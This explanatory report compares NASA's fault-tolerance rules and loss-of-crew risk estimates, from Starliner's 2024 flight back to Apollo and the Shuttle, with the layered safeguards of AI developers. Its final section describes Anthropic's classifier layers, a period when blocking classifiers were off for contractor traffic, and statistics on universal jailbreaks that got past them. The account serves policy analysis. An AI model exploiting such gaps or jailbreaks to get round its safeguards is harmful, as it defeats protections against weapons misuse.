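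An unsteered ballistic descent does not qualify as the dissimilar backup, because NASA classes it as an emergency measure. The Soyuz capsule's re-entry backup would therefore not satisfy this rule, although a company could include such a descent when estimating the risk to the crew. Spare parts, such as two computers stored in a locker, do not count toward fault tolerance unless the designer has connected them to the system.

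NASA was less strict about keeping backups apart. It wrote that companies "should" separate or protect redundant systems so that one event would not damage them all, but in these documents "should" indicates good practice, not a requirement. A company could therefore have the required number of backups without fully protecting them from such an event.

NASA could also grant an exception where a company could not provide the required fault tolerance. A note in the 2017 edition lists three grounds: the analysis can quantify the added risk with enough confidence, NASA decides that the risk is acceptable, or the company controls the hazard through standards and margins. Because the grounds are joined by "or", NASA could apparently accept a missing backup on its judgment alone. The 2010 text was stricter because it required standards and margins for every such exception.

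### What the companies decided and what NASA approved

Under NASA's *Crew Transportation Technical Management Processes* (2015), each company owned and controlled its design and safety analysis. The company listed the hazards, worked out how parts could fail and carried out the probabilistic risk assessment. The required level of fault tolerance depended on these analyses, so the company in effect first proposed how many backups to carry.

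NASA reviewed the hazard reports in three phases as the design matured. Each report had to describe the causes of a hazard, the failures that could lead to it, the controls and the method of verifying them. NASA could approve the analysis or find the controls inadequate. A company could propose its own engineering standards in place of many of NASA's, but NASA's standard applied until the agency accepted the alternative.

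A company that wanted an exception to a requirement had to compare the risk with and without it. The Commercial Crew Program's own boards then decided whether to grant it, so the program judged exceptions for vehicles it needed. The Technical Authorities provided some protection against this conflict of interest. In the 2010 process, they and the director of the Johnson Space Center had to endorse the certification package, including its list of exceptions, at each major milestone.

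The 2017 requirements called for an analysis to verify fault tolerance. A design passed if the analysis showed that the company had controlled every catastrophic hazard it had identified and had verified the controls. NASA also asked for a demonstration that the vehicle could isolate critical faults and switch to a backup in time, but this would test only the faults the safety analysis had identified. If the analysts missed a combination of failures that left a capsule unable to return, the demonstration could miss it too.

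### The Station's own rule

The Station program kept its two-fault rule for visiting vehicles. The 2010 certification document gives that rule precedence whenever a capsule is near the Station or docked to it. The 2017 requirements still list the Station's interface rules as part of the basis for certification. A capsule therefore had to meet different minimum levels of fault tolerance during a single flight.

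| Part of the flight | What the capsule must tolerate | Who decides on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and free flight | At least one failure, or more if the analysis requires it | Commercial Crew Program |
| Near the Station and docked | Any two failures, any two operator errors, or one of each | Space Station program |
| Deorbit burn to landing | Two failures, or one with a dissimilar backup, for steering functions, and at least one for other systems | Commercial Crew Program |

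The difference reflects who would be in danger. A capsule that went out of control near the Station could kill the Station's crew as well as its own. NASA divided its hazard reviews in a similar way. The Commercial Crew Program reviewed dangers to people in the capsule, and the two programs jointly reviewed dangers from approach, docking and departure.

A capsule keeps its thrusters when it leaves the Station, so backups added for the approach can also help during the return to Earth. But meeting the Station's rule does not guarantee meeting the rule for re-entry. After two failures near the Station, it may be safe to shut down some equipment and drift away, whereas a deorbit burn needs enough working thrusters to complete it.

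### Why the risk limit is 1 in 270 and also 1 in 200

The best-known figure for Commercial Crew is a loss-of-crew probability of 1 in 270, which was the highest average estimate NASA would accept for a 210-day Station mission in the 2010 document. Ascent and entry each had a separate limit of 1 in 1,000. NASA expected vehicles that met its requirements to be roughly ten times safer than the Space Shuttle during ascent and entry.

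Since Revision D of CCT-REQ-1130, in March 2015, the limit for the whole mission has been 1 in 200. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2015) explains in its revision log that the program changed the value and its verification to measure the design's robustness against meteoroids and orbital debris. Companies could no longer count precautions by the Station, such as inspecting the capsule's heat shield for damage, toward meeting the limit, because NASA wanted a limit that each company could manage by itself.

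The two figures therefore measure different things, so 1 in 200 is not necessarily a weaker standard. A vehicle that exactly met the 2015 limit would also meet the 2010 limit if the Station's precautions reduced the risk by about 26 percent.

Inspections can make that much difference because a crew that knows its capsule is damaged can wait for another one. NASA told analysts to assume that a rescue mission would work 97 to 99 percent of the time, apart from the rescue ship's own risk during re-entry. For example, a capsule might have an estimated risk of 1 in 200 without inspections, including a 1 in 400 risk of heat shield damage from debris that would otherwise be fatal. If inspections found half of these cases, the crew would usually survive them, and the total risk would fall to about 1 in 265, close to the older limit.

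Revision D set a single limit of 1 in 500 for ascent and entry combined. This equals the sum of the two earlier limits of 1 in 1,000 each, but it gives a designer more freedom. A capsule with a risk of 1 in 700 during ascent and 1 in 1,750 during entry would meet the combined limit, although its ascent would have failed the 2010 requirement.

The 2015 limits allow more risk during the months in orbit than the 2010 limits did. If ascent and entry use their full share, the risk allowed for the rest of the mission rises from about 1 in 587 to 1 in 333. A docked capsule is exposed to debris throughout that time, so the increase is consistent with the reason given in the revision log. It also makes the crew more dependent on inspections and rescue, which are outside the company's design.

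### Starliner's 2024 test flight

Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 with astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard. SpaceQ (2026), which reproduces the main findings of NASA's later investigation, reports that five thrusters on the service module shut off during the approach to the Station after the fault-detection software classified them as failing. For a time, the capsule could not fully control its position and orientation. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the five thrusters, and Starliner docked.

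NASA had planned a mission of eight to 14 days, but Starliner stayed in space for 93 days while engineers studied the flight data and ran tests on the ground. NASA then brought the capsule back empty in September 2024. Wilmore and Williams stayed on the Station and returned in a Crew Dragon in March 2025. The risk calculation had assumed that a crew would do much the same if its own capsule could not safely take it home.

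The empty capsule landed on target. According to The Space Review, two thrusters ran hotter than expected during the deorbit burn. One of the crew module's thrusters also failed to fire during the descent, and the system could not have tolerated another failure. NASASpaceflight (2026) considers this evidence that NASA was right to keep the astronauts on the Station, even though the capsule landed safely.

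If the failure of one crew module thruster used up all the fault tolerance, the system could tolerate only one failure when the descent began. The 2017 requirements would accept that for a steering function only if it had a dissimilar backup or NASA had granted an exception.

The flaw in the propulsion system for the deorbit burn is clearer. The investigators found that the system had lacked the required two-fault tolerance since early in development. Years of reviews had failed to reveal this. NASA's decision to relax the general rule to one fault did not cause the danger, because a stricter rule applied to this part of the flight.

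Even full compliance might not have prevented the thruster failures during the approach, because five thrusters failed and a two-fault rule covers only two failures. The investigators thought the most likely causes were partly vaporized oxidizer, deformed Teflon valve parts that restricted the flow, and heavy demands from the guidance system. Extra thrusters of the same design could have been exposed to all these conditions, so they might have failed too. Michigan Public (2026) reports that engineers had not established the root cause by February 2026.

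The helium leaks are an even clearer sign of a shared cause. Seven of the service module's eight helium manifolds leaked. If each manifold independently had a 1 in 10 chance of leaking, at least seven would leak on only about one flight in 1.4 million. The investigators' probable explanation is that the oxidizer degraded the seal material and that badly sized O-rings contributed. A leaking manifold may still do its job, so these were not seven complete failures. But multiplying the failure rates of separate manifolds would have told an analyst little about the risk of so many leaks.

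### What the investigators blamed

NASA published the investigation report on 19 February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Nobody was hurt, but NASA cited the loss of maneuverability near the Station and the financial damage.

The investigators blamed both NASA and Boeing. They found that NASA's "hands-off contract approach" had limited its knowledge of Starliner's development. They also found that Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate and that the company had not supervised its subcontractors closely enough, which left gaps in the testing needed to qualify the hardware. They criticized the Commercial Crew Program for putting the success of its providers ahead of technical rigor.

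Divided responsibility made matters worse. The Commercial Crew Program, the Station program and Boeing had overlapping roles, and it was unclear who had authority over some decisions. NASA teams outside the Commercial Crew Program felt excluded, while people in the program felt overwhelmed by outside advice. People also saw Commercial Crew and Boeing leaders as too willing to accept risk and too dismissive of dissent.

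Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator, considered these failures of leadership more troubling than the hardware problems. NASA acknowledged that its wish for two companies that could carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. That influence is a serious weakness in a process that lets NASA accept a missing backup when it judges the risk acceptable, because an agency that badly needs a second vehicle has a reason to judge the risk favorably.

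Boeing replied that it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and changed its culture in line with the findings, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*.

Thrusters had also caused trouble on Starliner's two earlier, uncrewed test flights. After the first flight, an independent team identified 61 corrective and preventive actions for two software problems, according to NASA. Engineers had found one of the problems, an error in the sequence for separating the service module, only because an earlier fault on the same flight prompted them to check the rest of the code.

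The report's lessons include better analysis of hazards and fault tolerance, more frequent measurements from the spacecraft, and qualification tests that better represent mission conditions. NASA's propulsion engineers had been working on similar ideas. *Lessons Learned and Gaps in Standards Related to Controlling Catastrophic Hazards* (Hurlbert and Albright, 2025) describes a proposed standard for crewed spacecraft propulsion that draws on experience from many programs. The standard keeps the one-fault minimum but would also require designers to identify the second failures that could cause a catastrophe.

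Hurlbert and Albright's proposed standard would require engineers to fire the whole propulsion system on the ground, with the thrusters grouped as they are on the spacecraft and fired in the pattern expected in flight. Engineers would have to finish qualifying the system before its first uncrewed flight. Testing thrusters one at a time can miss a problem that appears only when they work together. After the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, for example, engineers could reproduce one type of valve failure only by firing the complete system.

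These measures would improve on a simple count because they involve looking for the shared causes that make backups fail together. They would also require money and time, which a company with a fixed schedule may be reluctant to spend. The investigators found that years of working toward a launch that always seemed close had limited efforts to reduce risk and worn out the workforce.

At the time of the report, NASA planned another uncrewed Starliner test for April 2026, but Isaacman said he was prepared to delay it. He did not want to keep setting launch dates that the program could not meet.

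### What Crew Dragon's record can show

Crew Dragon had to meet the same requirements and had a much better record. It had carried astronauts since 2020 without losing a crew when the Starliner report came out. This is evidence that the approach can produce a working vehicle, and that neither the one-fault minimum nor commercial contracts made Starliner's problems inevitable. Isaacman nevertheless said that NASA's scrutiny should not depend on the contractor or its past success.

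Twenty safe flights are too few to confirm that a vehicle meets the limit of a 1 in 270 risk of losing its crew. A vehicle exactly at that limit would complete 20 flights without losing a crew about 93 percent of the time, but one with a risk of 1 in 30, nine times the limit, would also do so about half the time. With 95 percent confidence, 20 safe flights alone rule out only risks above about 1 in 7.

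NASA would need 808 flights without a loss to show with the same confidence that the risk was below 1 in 270. At two Station missions a year, that would take about four centuries. Even showing that the risk was below the limit of 1 in 200 would take 598 such flights. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, although engineers keep changing the vehicle and its parts get older.

One bad flight can cast more doubt on a low estimate of risk than 20 good ones can remove. NASA also limited the chance of losing a mission to 1 in 55, and its definition of a loss includes the crew having to wait on the Station because their capsule cannot bring them home. Starliner's first crewed flight would probably count as a lost mission. That outcome would have been surprising if the true chance was 1 in 55, but 11 times as likely if the vehicle failed one mission in five. The comparison is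 rough, because the limit applied to a 210-day mission and NASA flew this shorter one partly to find faults.

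## Can risk estimates be trusted in place of a count?

Risk estimates are useful for comparing designs, but for a new vehicle they are too uncertain to replace a minimum number of backups. A purely risk-informed rule depends on the quality of estimates that engineers have to make before the vehicle has flown much. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* gives a similar reason why NASA kept some prescribed features: "the inability to validate reliability driven analysis".

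To validate an estimate, engineers have to check it against evidence that was not used to produce it. They can test hundreds of copies of a valve, but the only complete test of a whole spacecraft, with its crew, software and ground controllers, is a flight.

### How many flights would be enough?

Suppose a vehicle has a probability p of losing its crew on each flight, and the flights are independent. It will complete n flights safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with confidence C that the risk is below p, NASA needs so many safe flights that a vehicle with a risk of p would have had only a 1 − C chance of completing them all:

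n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For Commercial Crew's original limit of 1 in 270, the formula gives these results:

| Confidence that the risk is below 1 in 270 | Flights needed without a loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 187 |
| 80% | 434 |
| 90% | 621 |
| 95% | 808 |

Even 50 percent confidence would take more flights than the Space Shuttle made in 30 years. If one of the flights killed its crew, NASA would need about 1,280 flights in total for 95 percent confidence.

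The formula requires many safe flights because it leaves out what engineers know from ground tests and analysis. Suppose that, based on this other evidence, they consider a risk of 1 in 270 and a risk of 1 in 30 equally likely. Each safe flight makes the lower figure slightly more likely, and after 98 of them they can be 95 percent sure of it. If the alternative is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 30, they need 465 safe flights. Evidence from the ground can therefore greatly reduce the number of flights needed, but the size of the reduction depends on which risks the engineers considered plausible at the start.

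### Apollo's discouraging numbers

Risk estimates can be far too high as well as too low. *Program Promotion Can Distort Space Systems Engineering and Deny Risk* (Jones, 2019) describes a calculation by Apollo's early design team, led by Joseph Shea. The team predicted that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely, even if every part of the system worked at least as well as anything built before. A full probabilistic risk assessment put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at less than 5 percent. NASA's Administrator feared that publishing the numbers could do "irreparable harm", and the agency cancelled the work.

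The rocket engineer Robert Lusser also expected Apollo to fail. *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (Jones, 2015) recounts that he multiplied the reliabilities of components that all had to work, announced that Apollo would not reach the Moon, and returned to Germany.

Apollo then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. If each attempt had had a 5 percent chance of success, a record that good would have occurred about once in 10 million programs. The analysts may have used pessimistic failure rates for components, or the people who worked on Apollo may have made extraordinary efforts to reduce the risk because they knew how dangerous it was, or both. An estimate describes a design at one moment, and if a frightening estimate leads engineers to improve the design, it is hard to judge afterwards how wrong the estimate was.

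Apollo's successful landings do not show that the program was safe. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) puts the chance of losing an Apollo crew at 1 in 10. If each of the nine crewed flights to the Moon had carried that risk, there would still have been a 39 percent chance of every crew coming home.

### The Shuttle: 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000?

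Apollo's success made NASA overconfident, according to Jones. The agency's head of reliability and safety concluded that "Statistics don't count for anything" and credited careful design with reducing risk. For the Shuttle, engineers calculated the risk of some subsystems but assessed the whole vehicle with qualitative methods such as the critical items list.

NASA still needed risk figures for the whole vehicle because it planned to use a Shuttle to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe powered by plutonium that an accident could scatter. A contractor's study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 flights. The study's sponsor at NASA replaced that figure with 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". The study then reported that the risk of losing a Shuttle during launch was between those two values.

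A second study, for the Air Force, criticized the substitution and estimated from the boosters' record that they would fail about once in 100 flights. In 1985, NASA's Johnson Space Center did its own analysis and put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000, and in January 1986 a booster failure destroyed Challenger.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, which Jones quotes at length, he wrote that estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 270 years before expecting to lose one.

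The range safety officer, who protected the public during launches, had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 of them, about 1 in 25, had failed. NASA officials objected that those rockets had no crews, and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". This argument is circular, because a crew makes a failure less acceptable but does not make the rocket more reliable unless engineers change something.

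The Shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two crews. A constant risk of 1 in 100 per flight would produce at least two losses in 39 percent of such programs, while a risk of 1 in 100,000 would do so in about one in 1.1 million. The estimates from the working engineers and the Air Force study were therefore close, even though they were based on little Shuttle data. But 135 flights are too few for a precise figure. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average risk runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

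After Challenger, NASA adopted probabilistic risk assessment for the Shuttle and estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 100. That estimate was more realistic, but it is weaker evidence for the method than a correct prediction before the accident would have been.

NASA underestimated the early risk mainly because its managers preferred their own judgment to the available data. They thought standard failure rates were too pessimistic given the attention NASA gave to safety. A retired NASA official said that some people at the agency "began to confuse desire with reality". Managers were also trying to win support for the Shuttle. NASA's Administrator had first promised 60 flights a year, and one employee recalled a fear that saying the wrong thing would get the program cancelled.

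The low estimates also affected the design. Jones thinks the fundamental mistakes were putting a fragile crew compartment beside the fuel tank and boosters and not including a launch-abort system. A team that expects to lose one vehicle in 100,000 flights has little reason to add the mass of an abort system.

This history is a stronger argument against letting a program choose its own numbers than against calculating risk. A fixed minimum is harder to argue away than an estimate, since a reviewer can see whether a backup exists. But a program can still waive a minimum, as NASA did for Challenger's booster joints, which it knew had no dependable backup.

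### Risks that a model leaves out

An honest estimate can still be too low if the model omits a way for the crew to die. Jones writes that nobody predicted the Apollo 1 fire or the Apollo 13 explosion, whereas NASA had seen the problems that led to the losses of Challenger and Columbia and ignored them. Better modelling might have helped with the Apollo accidents, but for the Shuttle accidents NASA needed to act on what it already knew.

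The oxygen tank that exploded on Apollo 13 had a heater with two protective switches. The switches were designed for 28 volts, but a change in procedure exposed them to 65 volts on the ground. They fused shut, so the heater stayed on and damaged the insulation on nearby wires. When the crew started the tank's fans in flight, a short circuit set fire to the insulation. The tank burst and damaged the second oxygen tank, which then leaked.

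The review board wrote that the accident "was not the result of a chance malfunction in a statistical sense". An analyst using the normal failure rate for oxygen tanks would have missed this sequence, because it depended on a mistake in one test procedure. Counting the two tanks as independent would also have been wrong.

Some risks left out of an estimate could have been known. Before Apollo 1, fires in other pure-oxygen atmospheres had killed several people. Shea recalled dismissing the idea of a fire in the spacecraft, unless there was a spark or the astronauts brought cigarettes, in a discussion a few months before the accident. The fire probably started with a spark from a wire or a piece of electrical equipment.

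A risk estimate can include causes that nobody has listed if it starts from the record of whole vehicles. The 121 failures in the range safety officer's count included design errors, bad procedures and surprises, which is probably why the count gave a better warning than failure probabilities assigned to each item on a worksheet. But earlier rockets differ from the new one, so engineers have to judge how much of the record still applies.

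Another way is to leave a margin between the calculated risk and the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 200. If engineers expect omitted causes to add as much risk as the causes in the model, the calculated risk has to be 1 in 400 or lower. If they expect the true risk to be ten times the calculated one, as happened with failures of the Space Station's life-support equipment, the calculated risk has to be 1 in 2,000 or lower. Nobody can calculate the right margin exactly, but past errors suggest that it should be large for a new vehicle and can shrink as the vehicle makes more flights.

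### Orion's heat shield

A rule that requires a minimum number of backups can't protect the crew where no backup is possible. Orion's heat shield has no backup, so it "simply has to work" (Krishna 2026, *Artemis II's last test*). NASA therefore had to rely on analysis and tests when it decided whether to send astronauts around the Moon with that shield.

The decision was difficult because the heat shield had been damaged on Orion's previous flight. When Orion returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed lunar mission, in December 2022, engineers found that charred material had broken away from the shield in more than 100 places, which they had not expected. David reports in *The Artemis 1 moon mission had a heat shield issue* that a crew would still have survived, because the cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature.

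The sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about Challenger, called the danger in such cases "the normalization of deviance". An organization sees a warning sign, nothing terrible happens, and people gradually come to treat the sign as normal. NASA did investigate the Artemis I damage thoroughly. It ran more than 100 tests with its contractors, and an independent team reviewed the work.

The shield consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it protects the capsule from heat. The investigators concluded that gas forming inside the blocks could not escape fast enough, so pressure built up and cracked the material. Artemis I had used a "skip" entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises out of it and then makes its final descent. NASA reproduced the problem on the ground using data from the flight and facilities that blast samples with extremely hot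 gas.

NASA kept the existing type of heat shield for Artemis II but shortened the distance the capsule could fly between entering the atmosphere and landing. NASA's analysis showed that this would limit the time the shield spent at the temperatures that had caused the damage. The agency left changes to the shield's material for Artemis III.

Some critics were not persuaded. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* recalls concerns that the shield would not hold up, and the former astronaut Charles Camarda compared the flight to Russian roulette. The concern had a real basis, because the new flight path would help only if NASA had identified the right cause, and NASA did not try the path without a crew first.

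The crew landed safely on 10 April 2026. NASA (2026) soon reported that the shield had lost less material than on Artemis I, with fewer and smaller damaged areas. In October, after a fuller analysis, NASA counted nine damaged spots, compared with 103 on Artemis I. It found that the shield had performed in line with predictions from analysis and ground tests, and credited the new flight path with reducing cracking and material loss tenfold.

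NASA predicted that a particular change would reduce a particular kind of heat shield damage on Artemis II, and it did. This is much better evidence than the safe landing alone, because Artemis I also landed safely despite its damage. The result supports NASA's explanation of the cause, but one flight cannot establish how often such a shield would fail.

Engineers were still extracting samples from the shield for tests in October. The result will also apply only partly to later flights. According to The Vanguard USA's *NASA* (2026), the shields for Artemis III and beyond have more uniform Avcoat that lets gas through more easily. That should address the cause directly, but NASA will again fly a crew behind a shield whose exact material has not yet returned from the Moon.

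### Risk limits for the Moon landings

NASA accepts much more risk for a Moon landing than for a trip to the Space Station. In March 2026 its Inspector General reported loss-of-crew thresholds for the first two Artemis landings of 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. This leaves about 1 in 120 for the launch, the journey and the return. The whole-mission threshold is nine times the 1 in 270 that NASA originally set for Commercial Crew. Part of the reason may be that a crew at the Moon has nowhere else to go. Spaceflight Now reports that NASA cannot rescue astronauts stranded in space or on the lunar surface during these missions.

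The thresholds allow less risk than the 1 in 10 given for Apollo but more than the Shuttle's actual loss rate of about 1 in 70. The comparisons are rough because a threshold is the most risk NASA will accept, not a prediction.

Confirming with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 30 would take 89 missions without a loss. NASA hoped to attempt two landings in 2028, so it has to rely on analysis and uncrewed tests. The Inspector General found gaps in both.

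SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that SpaceX's Starship lander has to lift off from the Moon in its uncrewed test but does not have to reach orbit, while Blue Origin's lander does. Neither test has to include life-support systems or airlocks. NASA officials said they had left out life support after weighing risk, cost and schedule. But a successful test would provide no flight data on how lunar dust affects that equipment, so the risk estimate for it would have to come from other sources.

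The elevator on SpaceX's lander shows why both a count and an estimate can mislead. It carries the crew between the surface and a cabin about 115 feet up. There is currently no other way back in, though NASA and SpaceX are looking for one. SpaceX is adding redundant mechanisms so that the elevator can survive a failure. But slopes near the Moon's south pole reach 20 degrees, and NASA requires the lander to tolerate a tilt of only 8 degrees. Too steep a tilt might jam every mechanism at once, a danger that neither counting the motors nor estimating each one's failure rate would reveal. The uncrewed test can't be relied on to reveal it either, because the test does not have to include the elevator.

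### What estimates are good for

An estimate can point to the right problem even when its total is wrong. The contractor's study for Galileo reported a total that was far too low, but its data showed that the boosters were much more dangerous than that total implied. NASA would have learned more from that finding than from the total.

Estimates are also more reliable for ranking risks than for adding them up. Suppose a program has enough spare mass for either a third computer, which would reduce the estimated risk by 1 in 5,000, or more debris shielding, which would reduce it by 1 in 1,000. If analysts have underestimated both risks by a factor of ten, the shielding is still five times as useful. The ranking changes only if their error is much larger for one risk than for the other. If they have underestimated only the computer risk by a factor of ten, the third computer would reduce the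 true risk by 1 in 500 and would be the better choice.

A rule that only counts backups doesn't help a designer compare the computer with the shielding or see that a second backup will fail for the same reason as the first. On the Ares I, a calculation that included common causes showed how little another string of avionics would add. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* describes the 2008 approach as treating reliability as "a commodity like mass or power", which designers can allocate where it does the most good. It concludes that engineers should consider fault tolerance together with reliability predictions and the aims of the mission.

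### How civil aviation combines the two rules

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires the designers of airliners to meet both a minimum and a risk limit. Its regulations define a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to compliance, explains the two requirements:

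- No single failure may be catastrophic. Designers must assume that any one part will fail on any flight, however unlikely that is.
- Every catastrophic condition must also be "extremely improbable", which means a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A condition that rare should never occur in the whole life of every airplane of that type.

Each requirement covers a weakness in the other. The first requirement rules out a single valve, however reliable, and the second rules out a pair of unreliable ones. The FAA allows exceptions to the first only in narrow cases, such as when it agrees that a theoretical failure is too physically implausible to expect. Separate rules cover some hazards, such as debris from a broken engine rotor.

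The FAA also defines a single failure to include any set of failures that the designer cannot show to be independent. If one burst tire could cut two hydraulic lines, for example, losing both would count as one failure. A designer therefore can't satisfy the minimum with backups that share an obvious weakness. NASA similarly says that redundancy alone is not enough, but the FAA includes this point in its definition of a single failure.

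Nobody can directly confirm a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours, because that would take about 3 billion hours without the failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Designers instead combine rates that they can check. Two independent units that each fail once in 30,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. The same fleet would need only 11 days to fly the 90,000 hours required to check one unit's rate. The calculation then depends mostly on whether the units are independent.

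The FAA began assigning numerical probabilities to system failures in 1982, as airplanes became more complex, and intended them to supplement engineering judgment. It still considers numerical analysis alone generally insufficient to show that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable. It does not think analysts can yet calculate how often crews or maintenance workers will make mistakes. It also does not apply the probability limit to certain evacuation equipment, because an evacuation can begin in too many ways. It instead requires that equipment to have particular design features or demonstrated reliability.

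NASA's current rule has the same basic structure as the FAA's: a spacecraft must tolerate at least one fault, and the risk to the crew must stay below a limit. The main difference is in the evidence, since an airline fleet can reveal a bad failure rate in weeks, while a crewed spacecraft may fly once or twice a year. NASA therefore has more reason than the FAA to keep its minimum, even though limits on mass make it harder for a spacecraft to meet.

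The FAA recently tightened its rules on backups that can fail unnoticed. Until 2024, its regulations let it certify an airplane in which one hidden failure plus one more failure could cause a catastrophe. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) announced a rule that limits the likelihood of such combinations when either failure could stay hidden for more than one flight. The agency's guidance suggests that the hidden part's failure rate, multiplied by the time between checks, should be no more than 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need to be checked at least every 100 hours.

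## What do AI policies say about the number of safeguards?

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models, both promise several layers of safeguards, but neither has committed to a minimum number. Each has described "four layers" that it had built or planned to build. Either could drop a layer without breaking its own rules, as long as it could still argue that the rest were enough.

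Both companies call their approach defence in depth, which means using several layers of safeguards so that harm requires more than one to fail. They have a version of NASA's analysis for deciding how much protection a system needs, but not its minimum requirement that a system tolerate one fault.

### From lists of controls to arguments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from AI. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current in November. Earlier editions defined "AI Safety Levels", each with a specific list of required controls. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its current protections, but it found such a list "overly rigid" for more capable future models. For those models, the policy instead describes the kind of argument a developer should make about the risk.

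Anthropic began to move away from prescribing specific safeguards in October 2024, when it replaced many of the detailed safeguards for AI Safety Level 3 with the outcomes they had to achieve. It wanted to be able to change its safeguards as it learned more about the risks. NASA had moved in the same direction in 2008, but it kept a minimum level of fault tolerance.

Under the policy, a developer whose model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons should make a "strong argument" about the risk from individuals and small teams. The argument should show that they will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the developer's products or by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on the model's behavior "and/or" ways to detect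 misuse quickly and act on it. Because of the "and/or", a developer could satisfy the wording on product misuse with a single layer of protection, such as strong restrictions without detection. It would still need precautions against theft, but those block a different route to the same harm.

Anthropic's plan for its own models is firmer. It promises to maintain or improve its level 3 protections, which include:

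- classifiers, which are AI models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content
- access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers
- attacks on the safeguards by testers, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and outside intelligence about new threats
- security controls

The details of the measures may change as long as the measures remain at least as robust, so the minimum applies to their strength, not their number.

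The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made the broader promise that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The 2026 edition separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on, and identifies flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

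### Four layers, or six?

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its level 3 safeguards, which would have "four main layers". The first was access control. The second was a set of classifiers that would screen conversations as they happened. The third was a set of slower, more thorough classifiers that would examine the model's answers afterwards. The fourth would detect successful attacks and respond to them.

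Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the safeguards the company built, and its summary lists six. Outside threat intelligence and rewards for reporting weaknesses now appear separately. Neither list includes training the model to refuse harmful requests, although the report counts this as a layer elsewhere.

The four planned layers also overlapped. The fourth layer's job was to detect successful attacks, and one way to do this was to use the slower classifiers from the third layer. If those classifiers missed an attack, the fourth layer might never respond to it. NASA's engineers had a similar problem in defining a "component". A rule that required four layers of AI safeguards would first need a definition of a layer.

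A list also doesn't show where each layer is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to this traffic route and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, so some protection remained, but anyone who counted layers from Anthropic's published list would have counted one too many for this group.

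### What Anthropic offered as evidence

Defence in depth was one of seven criteria in the level 3 standard. It required "a series of defensive layers", each designed to catch misuse that had passed the previous ones, but did not specify how many. The other criteria covered threat analysis, adversarial testing, quick repair, monitoring, trusted users and models that run on other companies' systems.

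Anthropic did not set a numerical target for the safeguards as a whole. It argued that nobody could use solid real-world statistics to quantify the risk of AI helping someone build such a weapon. Instead, it identified the most likely routes to harm and tried to put "significant obstacles" in each. NASA faced the same difficulty with new spacecraft but still set limits on estimated risk.

The safeguards report still contains a lot of quantitative evidence, mostly about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly any question in a field. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four of them got past the classifiers on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed might be less robust,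 because they were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless questions.

Another test measured how much a successful jailbreak would help. Anthropic divided 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. People who used a jailbreak on the protected model did no better than people who had only internet search. People with an unprotected model did significantly better than both. With such small groups, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the model as much.

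The closest thing to a performance figure for the whole system is Anthropic's forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Someone who needed help over a month might therefore be able to bypass the safeguards on three to six days.

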